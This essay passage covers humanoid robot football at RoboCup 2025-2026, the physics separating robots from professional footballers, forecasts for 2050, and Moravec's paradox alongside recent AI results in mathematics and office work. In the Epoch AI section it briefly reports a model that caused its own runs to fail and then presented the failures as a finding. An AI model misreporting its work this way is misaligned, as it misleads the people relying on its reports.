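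The other change was that teams could buy capable robots. The South Korean company Robotis had already introduced a small humanoid in 2011 that could walk, kick and get up after a fall. Gerndt and colleagues report that by 2014 half of the teams applying to the league for the smallest humanoids used it or a robot based on it. Larger humanoids remained expensive and fragile for another decade. In July 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced one about 1.2 metres tall for $5,900.

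Tech United, which had spent nearly twenty years on wheeled robots, bought its first humanoid in May 2025. That August it entered the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where the organisers supplied robots to nearly thirty football teams. According to Cursor's *Tech United ends in Humanoid Robot Games prelims*, the robots came with software for walking and recognising the ball, which teams could improve. Even after these improvements, a robot might wander off the field during a match. Tech United lost two matches, drew one and went out.

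Cursor, Eindhoven's university newspaper, called these the first five-a-side humanoid matches in a global competition. Nao teams had been playing five a side since 2013, so the claim is true only of larger humanoids. Tsinghua Hephaestus, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the tournament. It had also won RoboCup's humanoid championship that year.

The wheeled Middle Size League did not take place at RoboCup 2025 because too few teams had registered, and Cursor reported that RoboCup planned to phase it out within two years.

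The humanoid leagues grew just as quickly. According to *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Davidson, 2026), the number of teams in the competition for the largest robots rose from four in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and many used the Booster T1, a robot from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. Electronics For You reported that more than 70 per cent of teams used Booster's robots in 2026.

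The new robots were no faster than Honda's Asimo, a humanoid 120 centimetres tall that could run at 9 kilometres an hour, or 2.5 metres a second. But Honda did not make Asimo available to university teams. B-Human had its new robots for less than six months before the tournament, and its team in Incheon consisted of ten students and one doctoral candidate. The change in 2025 and 2026 was therefore more in how many groups could own a good humanoid than in what the best one could do.

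### The 2026 tournaments

For 2026, RoboCup merged the Nao league with the older humanoid league to form the Humanoid Soccer League, which has three divisions based on robot size and weight. Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*, listed the top three teams in each.

| Division | Champion | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Invic, Wuhan University | Hamburg Bit-Bots | GeoHBots, China University of Geosciences |
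| Middle | B-Human, University of Bremen and DFKI | HTWK Robots, Leipzig | Rhoban, University of Bordeaux |
| Large | Tsinghua Hephaestus | CAU Mountain&Sea, China Agricultural University | Water, Beijing Information Science & Technology University |

In the large division, Tsinghua Hephaestus won the final 6–2 after a 1–1 first half, according to Tsinghua University (2026). UT Austin Villa, a team from the University of Texas, came fourth despite some basic mistakes. Its robots were bad at searching for the ball because the field was much larger than the team's home field, and they took so long to line up shots that defenders could block them. At free kicks, a robot repeatedly tried to pass when it had no team-mates on the field. The team also had to borrow a third robot with different cameras, and spent much of the first two days adapting its software to that robot and the field.

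All sixteen teams in the middle division used the same robot, the Booster K1, so differences in hardware cannot explain the results. B-Human won all eight of its matches, scoring 73 goals and conceding three, and beat HTWK Robots 6–0 in the final. DFKI attributes much of this success to the movements B-Human had trained itself. The team also had years of experience with passing and positioning from the Nao league, and it could keep most of its software from that league.

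DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that B-Human won two more tournaments in Beijing in August, on fields of 22 by 14 metres. It beat HTWK Robots in both finals, 9–0 and 13–3. Including the German Open in March, it won all 24 of its competitive matches that year, scored 283 goals and conceded 12. These scores are about as one-sided as those from 2023, so the larger fields and the faster, sturdier robots are better evidence that humanoid football had improved.

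### Eleven against eleven

B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in an eleven-a-side demonstration match in Incheon on 5 July 2026, after the finals. The match did not count toward any title. Its main advance was the number of players, since Nao teams had never had more than seven. B-Human's old method of assigning positions would have been too slow for teams of eleven.

The robots were about 95 centimetres tall and weighed 19.5 kilograms each. The field measured at most 22 by 14 metres, or 308 square metres. A standard professional pitch covers 7,140, about 23 times as much. Shorter players need less room, so some of that difference is fair. Scaling the pitch down from a person 180 centimetres tall to a robot of 95 centimetres gives

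7,140 × (95 ÷ 180)² ≈ 1,990 square metres.

Even allowing for the robots' height, the field was less than a sixth of the size it should have been. Each player had an average of 14 square metres, compared with 325 in a professional match. The longest possible pass, from corner to corner, was 26 metres instead of 125.

The match also lasted only one half. Electronics For You called it a 45-minute match, but that figure may come from human football. Regular RoboCup halves last ten minutes, and the article also misreports the score of the official final as 4–0 instead of 6–0.

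RoboCup announced the match as the first between "two full-sized humanoid robot teams". This is true only if "full-sized" means eleven players per team. The robots were about half the height of an adult, and much taller humanoids had been playing each other at RoboCup for years in teams of two. The announcement also called the match a "full-sized soccer game", but the field was too small for that.

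B-Human played another eleven-a-side demonstration in Beijing that summer, against a team called HTWhIRLK. The tournament matches there were still five a side.

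## What still separates robots from professional footballers

On 26 August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The best time at the same robot games a year earlier was over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). B-Human's football robots, which won RoboCup's middle division in July, reach only 2 metres a second, a slow jog. No humanoid can yet both outrun a professional footballer and play football.

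The table compares recent robot results with typical figures for a professional. The robot results come from several machines, and no single robot has achieved them all.

| Ability | Robots | Professional | What robots mainly lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | 12.7 m/s in a prototype, 2 m/s in matches | About 10 m/s at most | Speed in a robot that can also play |
| Turning | 120° a second in matches | A half-turn in about half a second | Balance and motor power |
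| Stopping from a sprint | Hit a padded barrier | Six or seven metres from 8 m/s | Balance |
| Lasting a match | 21 km on a road, 20 to 30 minutes in matches | 10 to 12 km in 90 minutes | Batteries and durability |
| Shooting | 13 m/s | 22 to 35 m/s | Motor power and balance |
| Stopping a pass | 1.8 seconds, ball runs on 1.1 m | Usually one touch | Practice with realistic ball contact |
| Taking a shoulder charge | Small robots are too light | Usually stays upright | Weight and quick steps |
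| Getting up | About a second for a 51 cm robot | One or two seconds | Durability in larger robots |
| High balls | A laboratory goalkeeper punches them away | Heads, volleys or catches them | Perception and anticipation |

### The race to a pass

In 2024 Rossi and colleagues judged electric motors far inferior to human muscle and hoped artificial muscles would close the gap. Electric motors have since proved good enough for running in a straight line. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra's developer made the torso and waist lighter and improved the motors and control software. The robot took more than 50 quick, short steps in its first record run, compared with Bolt's 41, and did not tire toward the end as sprinters do. TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026) reports that a Unitree prototype reaches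 12.66 metres a second, slightly faster than Bolt's peak speed.

Suppose a team-mate plays the ball into space 20 metres from a player who is standing still. The time the player needs to reach it is roughly

time = distance ÷ top speed + time lost while speeding up.

A professional who reaches 9 metres a second and loses 0.8 seconds at the start needs 20 ÷ 9 + 0.8 = 3.0 seconds to reach a ball 20 metres away. One of B-Human's robots, moving at about 2 metres a second, needs about 20 ÷ 2 + 0.2 = 10.2 seconds, plus another 1.5 if it has to turn round first. In 10.2 seconds the professional could run about 85 metres, so a defender near the far end of the pitch could beat the robot to the ball.

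Tiangong Ultra would do much better, covering the 20 metres in about 2.5 seconds if its top speed is about 13 metres a second. At that speed, its 100-metre time of 8.64 seconds implies that it loses 8.64 − 100 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.95 seconds at the start. The sports scientist Iain Hunter thought it started more slowly, and estimated that Bolt would have been almost two seconds ahead after five metres. This is hard to reconcile with the official times, because Bolt needed about 1.3 seconds for those five metres. Even in its slower record run of 9.39 seconds, the robot would have had to cover the other 95 metres at more than 15 metres a second.

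But Tiangong Ultra would reach the ball and run straight past it. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) describes how it hit the padded barrier at the finish of one race and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. A runner who brakes steadily at *a* metres per second squared from a speed of *v* needs a distance of

*v*² ÷ 2*a*.

A professional running at 8 metres a second who brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 6.4 metres. A robot running at 12 metres a second would need 14.4 metres, even if it could brake as hard. Professionals also change direction hundreds of times in a match. The sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang told reporters that she had not yet seen the sprinting robots turn, slow down or decide to avoid an obstacle. RoboCup's robots do all of these things, but at a fifth of a professional's top speed.

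### Energy for ninety minutes

A professional covers 10 to 12 kilometres in a match, averaging about 2 metres a second, including time spent standing or walking. B-Human's robots would have to move at top speed for the whole 90 minutes to cover as much ground. Their matches usually last 20 minutes, or 30 at the Beijing games.

Some humanoids have already run further than a footballer does in a match. In April 2026 a robot made by Honor ran a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself, an average of 7 metres a second, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Steady running on a road is much easier on motors and batteries than repeated sprints and stops, so the run is good evidence that robots can cover the distance but only weak evidence that they could do so while playing football.

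A rough calculation suggests that batteries are a manageable problem. DURUS, a humanoid of 79.5 kilograms that Rossi and colleagues count among the most efficient walkers, used about 13 joules to move each kilogram one metre. Over 11 kilometres, a robot like it would need

79.5 × 13 × 11,000 ≈ 11.4 million joules,

or 3.2 kilowatt-hours. Good lithium batteries store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the robot would have to carry nearly 13 kilograms of them. Sprinting, kicking and getting up would add to that, but changing batteries at half-time would halve the load.

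### Shooting and staying upright

In *MESSI* (2026), simulated footballers strike the ball with the instep at 22 to 35 metres a second, a fair guide to how hard people shoot. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) cite a peak speed of 13.1 metres a second for the strongest shooting result from a real full-size humanoid. A ball's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a shot at 26 metres a second takes about four times as much energy as one at 13.1.

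That robot missed its target by an average of 0.73 metres from three metres away. From 20 metres, the same error in angle would put the ball almost five metres off target.

Stronger motors alone would not fix this, because the force that speeds up the ball also pushes the robot off balance. Syarubany and colleagues taught a Unitree G1 humanoid seven kicks in different directions, but the ball left at only 2 to 4 metres a second. When they raised the reward for shooting several-fold in an earlier simulation, the robot could no longer stay on its feet. In simulated kicks from a standing start, 17 per cent passed within half a metre of a target five metres away, compared with 12 per cent when the robot went into the kick at full speed.

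Collisions are a worse problem for small robots. Suppose an 80-kilogram player moving at 3 metres a second bumps into one of B-Human's 19.5-kilogram robots, and the two move off together. The robot is suddenly travelling at

80 × 3 ÷ (80 + 19.5) ≈ 2.4 metres per second.

To come to rest without falling after a bump, a robot has to put a foot down about *v*√(*h* ÷ *g*) away, at a spot engineers call the capture point. Here *v* is the robot's speed, *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. A robot knocked into motion at about 2.4 metres a second, with its centre of mass half a metre up, needs a step of 54 centimetres, more than half its height. After the same bump, a professional of 80 kilograms would move at only 1.5 metres a second and need a step of about 48 centimetres, roughly a quarter of their height.

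A robot as heavy as a professional would have the same physical advantage, but it would also hit the ground harder. Small robots already get up quickly after a fall, but Rossi and colleagues warned in 2024 that a fall could permanently damage even robots smaller than a person. A professional match would involve many falls, with few chances for repairs.

### What stronger motors would not fix

A robot with perfect motors would still need to control the ball. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, trained one program to run, dribble, kick and stop passes on a G1. They first had a simulated robot imitate about two and a half hours of recorded human football. From this they built a motion prior, a network that generates a human-like next movement from the robot's current posture. The football program then learned only to correct those movements, which kept it from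 moving in strange ways.

It worked well in simulation, but the real robot was clumsier.

| Skill | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a pass | 0.78 s | 1.84 s |
| Distance the ball ran on | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |
| Error in the direction of a kick | 4° | 10° |
| Error in the speed of a kick | 8% | 47% |

Shao and colleagues suspect that the ball explains the difference between the simulated and real robots' kicks. Their simulated ball was rigid, while a real one squashes against the foot, which changes how long they touch and how the ball leaves. Poor vision and lack of power can't explain the difference, because motion-capture cameras around the room tracked the ball for the robot, and the real robot kicked harder than intended. Better simulation or practice on the real robot might remove the difference. For now, a kick 10 degrees off would miss a team-mate 20 metres away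 by more than three and a half metres.

Robots that rely on their own cameras also struggle with moving balls. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a humanoid chased and kicked a ball rolling across its path. It succeeded more than half the time as long as the ball rolled slower than 0.5 metres a second. A firm professional pass is about thirty times as fast. In *SkillX* (2026), Ye, Ruan and colleagues later combined stopping, dribbling and shooting on a robot that can use onboard vision.

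Balls in the air are harder still, and some football robots ignore them on purpose. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, the UCLA robot that won the league for the largest humanoids in 2024. Its program discards any ball detected more than 30 centimetres off the ground as a probable mistake. This was sensible at RoboCup, where the ball nearly always rolled, but it would make the robot ignore any cross through the air. ARTEMIS also misjudged the distance to field markings by about 1 per cent within two metres and 10 per cent beyond eight. A 10 per cent error would misplace a ball 20 metres away by two metres.

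A player also has to act before the ball arrives. A cross at 20 metres a second moves 33 centimetres between two images from a camera that takes 60 a second, so a robot that goes to where it last saw the ball will miss. It has to predict the ball's flight and start jumping early. The robot in *Humanoid Goalkeeper* (2025) manages part of this, diving to punch flying balls away. But it also dives for balls that are going wide, and it can't yet catch or prepare for a second shot. The B-Human team's robots will have to learn to see flying balls before they can head them, and *B-Human '26* lists flying balls as the first priority for future work.

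*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much perception matters by giving AI agents the same simulated robots and tasks under different conditions. One task was to head a ball ten times. Agents succeeded when they had full information about the simulation, but managed only one to five headers from camera images. The motors were identical in both cases, so they were not the obstacle. Across 391 varied tasks, the best agent solved 77 per cent with full information and unlimited restarts, but only 30 per cent with a robot's own sensors. Restarts accounted for more of that gap than exact information did, and a robot in a football match cannot restart after a mistake.

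Anticipation also decides who wins the race to a pass. A defender who guesses the pass half a second before the kick gains about 4.5 metres at full speed, more than a robot that already runs at human pace could gain from any plausible improvement in its motors. B-Human's robots predict where a rolling ball will stop, but their teamwork is simpler. The team changes formation according to how far up the field the ball has been for some time and how many players are available, without adjusting to how the opponents are playing. The eleven-a-side match in Incheon showed that these rules can organise a full team, but the opponents were robots with similar limitations.

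### What RoboCup's researchers expected

Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues surveyed 39 people in the field, including 17 students and 12 professors, before most of these results. The participants first described the biggest challenges in their own words. They then ranked twelve research areas by difficulty and by importance for the 2050 match, and predicted when humans and robots would first play a full match and what the score would be in 2050.

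| Research area | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 1 | 1 |
| Awareness of surroundings | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness | 3 | 2 |
| Decision-making | 4 | 3 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Computer vision | 8 | 11 |
| Energy | 10 | 7 |

Locomotion (walking and running) came first on both lists and was also the challenge people mentioned most often before they saw the list. The 2026 sprints make the ranking look partly out of date, although running while turning, braking and being pushed is still unsolved. Computer vision ranked surprisingly low, perhaps because respondents were thinking of finding a ball on the grass, which robots do well, and counted following a cross as part of awareness.

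The median predicted date for a first full match between humans and robots was 2040. Answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, apart from one person who wrote 9999 and two who gave dates in the past. The 27 people who expected the humans to win in 2050 predicted a median margin of five goals, but the average was almost thirteen because a few predicted much larger margins. The eight who expected the robots to win predicted a closer match, with a median margin of two and a half goals. Fourteen of the 39 respondents thought the robots would not score at all.

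Many people in this small, self-selected group probably had a professional interest in the problems they ranked highest. The survey also came out in 2023, before humanoids could run at human speed. That year a University of Toronto student wrote in *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* that his learned kicks and walks had failed on a real robot, and that no team in the humanoid league had yet made such methods work on one. Three years later B-Human won the middle division with robots that learned to walk and kick this way. The same 39 people might well give earlier dates today, at least for the first match.

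### What forecasters expect

In May 2025 the nine forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic, but they were predicting a win over professionals who need not be champions, which is easier. They gave robots a 50 per cent chance of such a win by December 2044 and a 75 per cent chance by July 2058. Drawing a straight line between these forecasts gives about 59 per cent by the start of 2050. This is consistent with the 55 per cent chance, on a separate question, that RoboCup will announce such a win before 2050, since robots could also win a match that didn't involve RoboCup.

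A third forecast, Metaculus' *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer) penalty shootout*, has a deadline of 1 January 2035. The combined forecast fell from 75 per cent in May 2025 to 55 per cent in September 2026, when 39 people had contributed, even though robots improved enormously in that time. Forecasters may have reacted to having less time before the deadline, or a few newcomers may have moved the number, which changed by seven points in a single week. With so few forecasters, a difference of ten or twenty points means little.

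### For and against 2050

The best case that robots will succeed starts with how quickly the physical gaps are closing. Humanoids cut their best 100-metre time by more than a quarter in one year. In 2026 they also beat human records over 400 and 1,500 metres and in the high jump, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. The champions of 2050 will probably run and shoot about as well as today's, while robots have twenty-four years to improve. A skill that works on one robot can be copied to the whole team overnight. AI may also take over much of the engineering. In the football task set by Wang, Wang and colleagues, when AI agents had to work from sensors, those with a graphics processor trained their own control programs, and only those trained programs won.

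The best argument against the football prediction is that a player needs all the abilities in one body at once, and combining them has reduced performance. Syarubany and colleagues trained a separate program for each of their seven kicks, and these hit the target area 33 per cent of the time on average. When they merged them into one program, accuracy fell to 15 per cent. Shao and colleagues combined skills more successfully, but their full program stopped 83 per cent of simulated passes, compared with 95 per cent for one trained without human motion. Small failures also add up. A team that completes 85 per cent of its passes, as good professional teams do, will complete five in a row 44 per cent of the time, while a team that completes half of them will do so 3 per cent of the time.

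Under the limits that Stone and his colleagues proposed, robots may not run faster than the fastest human, so any speed beyond that would not help them win. They would have to win through touch, anticipation and teamwork, where there is the least evidence of progress and most of it comes from single robots in laboratories.

The results of 2026 justify more optimism about robots' bodies than the RoboCup respondents had, but not much more about their play. Robots seem about as likely as not to beat some professional team by 2050, and considerably less likely to beat the champions within human limits.

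### Tests along the way

These tests can show before 2050 who is right about robot footballers. The robots would use only their own sensors and stay within human limits on speed and strength. The dates are judgements about when robots should pass each test if they are on course to beat the World Cup champions by 2050.

| Test | Ability it checks | Pass by |
|---|---|---|
| Run 20 metres, stop within a metre of a mark and run back, ten times without a fall | Braking and turning | 2029 |
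| Stop nine out of ten passes at 15 m/s within a metre, then return them accurately | Vision and touch | 2031 |
| Reach and head half of the crosses that a good amateur would reach | Anticipation and balls in the air | 2034 |
| Win a penalty shoot-out against professionals | Shooting and goalkeeping | 2035 |
| Beat a good adult amateur team, eleven a side, over ninety minutes | Everything together | 2040 |

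The penalty shoot-out is the only part of the game with a public forecast, but it is a poor guide to the rest. The ball starts at rest, nobody tackles, and players don't have to coordinate with teammates. The kicker mainly needs power. A penalty at 13 metres a second takes 0.85 seconds to reach the goal 11 metres away, which is long enough for a professional goalkeeper to see where it is going and dive. At 26 metres a second, the goalkeeper has only 0.42 seconds and must guess which way to dive.

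A test is more informative when the two sides disagree more about its likely result. Suppose an optimist about 2050 gives robots a 90 per cent chance of winning a shoot-out by 2035, and a sceptic gives them 60 per cent. A win would favour the optimist by only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1. If the robots haven't won by then, that would favour the sceptic by 40 to 10, or 4 to 1. For the match against amateurs, the optimist might say 80 per cent and the sceptic 20. Either result would then favour one side by 4 to 1, ten years before the 2050 deadline.

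## Why thinking tasks fell before bodily ones

In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The robots that had won RoboCup's middle division that summer could not yet head a ball. Prokopenko and Budden had expected software to improve faster than hardware. They were right that a gap would open, but hardware explains only part of it, since some humanoids can outrun Olympic sprinters and still cannot play football.

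### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely.

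He explained the difference partly by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People find walking effortless and algebra hard because they inherit an excellent design only for walking.

The other part of his explanation was computing power. A computer can add two ten-digit numbers with about a thousand transistors, while a person uses a vast number of neurons that evolved for other purposes. In 1989 a computer calculated pi to over a billion decimal places. William Shanks, who held the record for calculation by hand, had spent years reaching 707 places by 1873 and made a mistake at the 528th. In vision, people had the advantage. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that a single image filled the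 memory of a typical laboratory computer, which took hours to analyse it seriously. Human vision does far more analysis many times a second.

### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

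Progress was abrupt. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a lesser result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier, but the proof came three months later.

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself and not a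 similar statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

OpenAI's models had already produced several major results. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that in late August about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved within 88 hours that the equations sometimes break down. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results. One proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about how waves focus. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The third put part of the theory of the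 strong nuclear force on a rigorous footing. People did not prove local smoothing in two dimensions until 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension, and a Lean version was ready a day later, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

Software has advanced similarly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, described a contest to write a kernel, a small program that tells a graphics chip how to carry out a calculation. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote one that ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised version in a standard AI library, and the next best model's kernel ran 14.4 times as fast.

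Ordinary office work has been harder to automate. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a study or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, one of the two, GPT-6 Astra, set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, drew a cluttered chart even though it had received many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

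*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models did better in November, but none of the six that Epoch tested met its standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 82 per cent, but a result that meets four fifths of the requirements can still be useless if it lacks the conclusion.

AI agents have also improved at freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 on an index of paid work in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the index began in 2025.

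By December 2026, machines had surpassed the brain in computing speed and on many fixed tests, including some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Publicly available models had surpassed it at some intellectual work, but not nearly all, and they were far from replacing most workers. The leading companies' unreleased models are stronger, so these tests may understate what AI can do.

### Table tennis, running and housework

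The best physical result is probably in table tennis. In its first official-rules matches against strong players, in April 2025, Sony's robot arm Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals, according to Particle.news' *Sony’s Ace Robot Reaches Expert-Level Table Tennis, With Wins Over Pros*. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reported that Ace beat three of four new opponents that December, losing only to a professional. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

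| Task | Date | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table tennis | April 2025 | Won 3 of 5 matches against elite players, 0 of 2 against professionals | Official rules, cameras around the court |
| Table tennis | February–April 2026 | Beat seven ranked professionals | Official rules |
| Half-marathon | April 2025 | 2 h 40 min 42 s | Robot followed a human guide |
| Half-marathon | April 2026 | 50 min 26 s | Robot navigated by itself |
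| 100 metres | August 2026 | 8.64 s | Straight track |
| Loading a dishwasher | October 2025 | Three items in about five minutes | A person operated the robot remotely |
| Fifty household tasks | Late 2025 | 26% of the possible score | Simulated homes |

Ace had advantages that no human player has. Fortune (2026) reported that it used nine cameras around the court, along with sensors that measured the ball's spin. It also didn't have to balance on legs. Its cameras alone would disqualify it under the limits that Stone, Quinlan and Hester proposed for football. But Ace had to return shots that skilled people deliberately made difficult, which is much stronger evidence of physical skill than running down an empty track.

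Housework remains the weakest of the three. The dishwasher result comes from Joanna Stern's test of Neo, a humanoid robot made by 1X, for *The Wall Street Journal*. The simulated tasks come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which robots attempt long chores, such as tidying a room and preparing food, and get partial credit for unfinished work.

### Testing the explanations

Evolution explains why people misjudged the difficulty. Minsky pointed out that we are least aware of what our minds do best, so a researcher can list the steps of a proof but not the steps of catching a cup. Moravec's 1985 essay *Robots That Rove* added evidence from other animals. Animals that stay in one place have about a hundred neurons, slugs and worms have a thousand, and the smartest insects have a million, while seeing in images takes a billion.

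But the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire them. Robots learned to run before they learned to use their hands. If older skills were always harder to reproduce, the order would have been the reverse, since animals ran long before any of them had hands. Vision is also far older than language, yet programs could name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people by 2015, roughly ten years before they could pass for people in conversation.

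Moravec's argument about computing power was convincing for the robots of the 1970s, but it does not explain the gap today. A neural network that controls a humanoid's walking typically has no more than about a million parameters and chooses new joint positions perhaps 50 times a second. With one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, that comes to

2 × 10⁶ × 50 = 10⁸ operations per second.

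Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one word or piece of a word, enough to keep the robot walking for over two hours. The robot would need many more operations to see and plan, but walking itself, which had seemed to need so much computing, turned out to need very little once engineers had a good way to train it.

A shortage of data is a better explanation. LLaMa's 15 trillion words and pieces of words would take one person roughly 780 million hours to read. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist announced that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, nearly 3,000 times less, though this was one of the largest such collections at the time. The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling objects contains more raw information than an hour of reading, but nobody has a collection of physical data comparable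 to the internet. The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ace learned to control its shots in simulation, without a huge archive of robots playing table tennis.

Practice is also easier for a program that proves theorems than for a robot. TechSpot explains that a learning system can improve at writing proofs and computer programs through repeated attempts and corrections, because each attempt clearly passes or fails. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did 880,000 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about a hundred years' worth, in under four days. A company could buy 10,000 of Unitree's cheapest humanoids for about $59 million and run them for just as long, but they would fall and wear out, and people would have to put the objects they handled back after each attempt.

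Mathematics also tolerates failure much better than physical work does. Suppose that a program's attempts at a proof fail 99 per cent of the time and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

Now suppose that a robot performs each action correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that a job takes 500 actions with no chance to correct a mistake. It finishes the job with probability

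0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

A system that is nearly always wrong can still be excellent at mathematics if a checker picks out the correct proof. Robots can't recover from some of their mistakes, so a household robot may be useless even if it rarely makes one. It can pick up a sock it has dropped, but it can't undo dropping a glass. In football, a player who loses the ball gives it to the opponents at once.

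Robots struggle with bodily tasks because they are inconsistent when the situation varies a great deal, not because they are too slow. A table-tennis ball travelling at 20 metres a second crosses the length of the table in 0.14 seconds, less time than a person needs to react, and the robot Ace returns such shots well enough to beat professionals. People cope by reading the opponent's movement before the shot. A robot with fast cameras can wait longer, so the need to respond quickly may even favour machines.

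Having a person control a robot can help separate the limits of its hardware from those of its software. If the person still does badly, the software is not the only problem. Neo's operator knew how to use a dishwasher but still needed minutes for a job that takes seconds by hand. Some of the delay came from steering the robot through a headset with little sense of touch, so the test makes the hardware look worse than it is. It is still evidence that robot hands are a real obstacle in housework, whereas motors are no longer an obstacle in running.

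How easily a task can be repeated and automatically checked explains more of the evidence than the other explanations do, because it also fits the exceptions. Epoch's tasks are entirely mental, but no program can reliably distinguish a good research plan from a bad one, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on such open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Table tennis is physical, but a simulator can run millions of games and count the points.

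### How selective is the paradox?

As early as 1983, Allen Newell, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, called it a myth of the field that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals are hard. There are many counterexamples to that claim. In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control from take-off to landing, and in 1961 General Motors put a robot arm to work lifting hot metal parts. No program could then understand a children's story, and none beat a top player at Go, a purely mental game, until 2016.

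The paradox draws its examples from only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Machines succeeded early | Still hard for machines in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for most people | Sorting coins by size | Loading a dishwasher |
| Hard for most people | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Designing an informative experiment |

People rarely mention coin sorting or experiment design because neither surprises anyone. Suppose that how hard a task is for people had no relation to how hard it is for machines, and that we split a long list of tasks in half by each kind of difficulty. About a quarter of the tasks would fall into each of the four groups, and half would look paradoxical because they were easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. A collection of striking examples therefore cannot show that tasks people find hard are generally easy for machines. To show that, someone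 would have to draw up a list of tasks without knowing how machines performed on them.

The objection shows that the paradox is not a general law, but a task's difficulty for people is still a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Simon and Minsky went wrong by taking success at hard mental tasks as a sign that easier ones would soon follow. People should also be cautious about the opposite inference. A machine that had proved the Riemann hypothesis might still plan a bad experiment, and its failure to load a dishwasher would not mean that it would take decades to learn.

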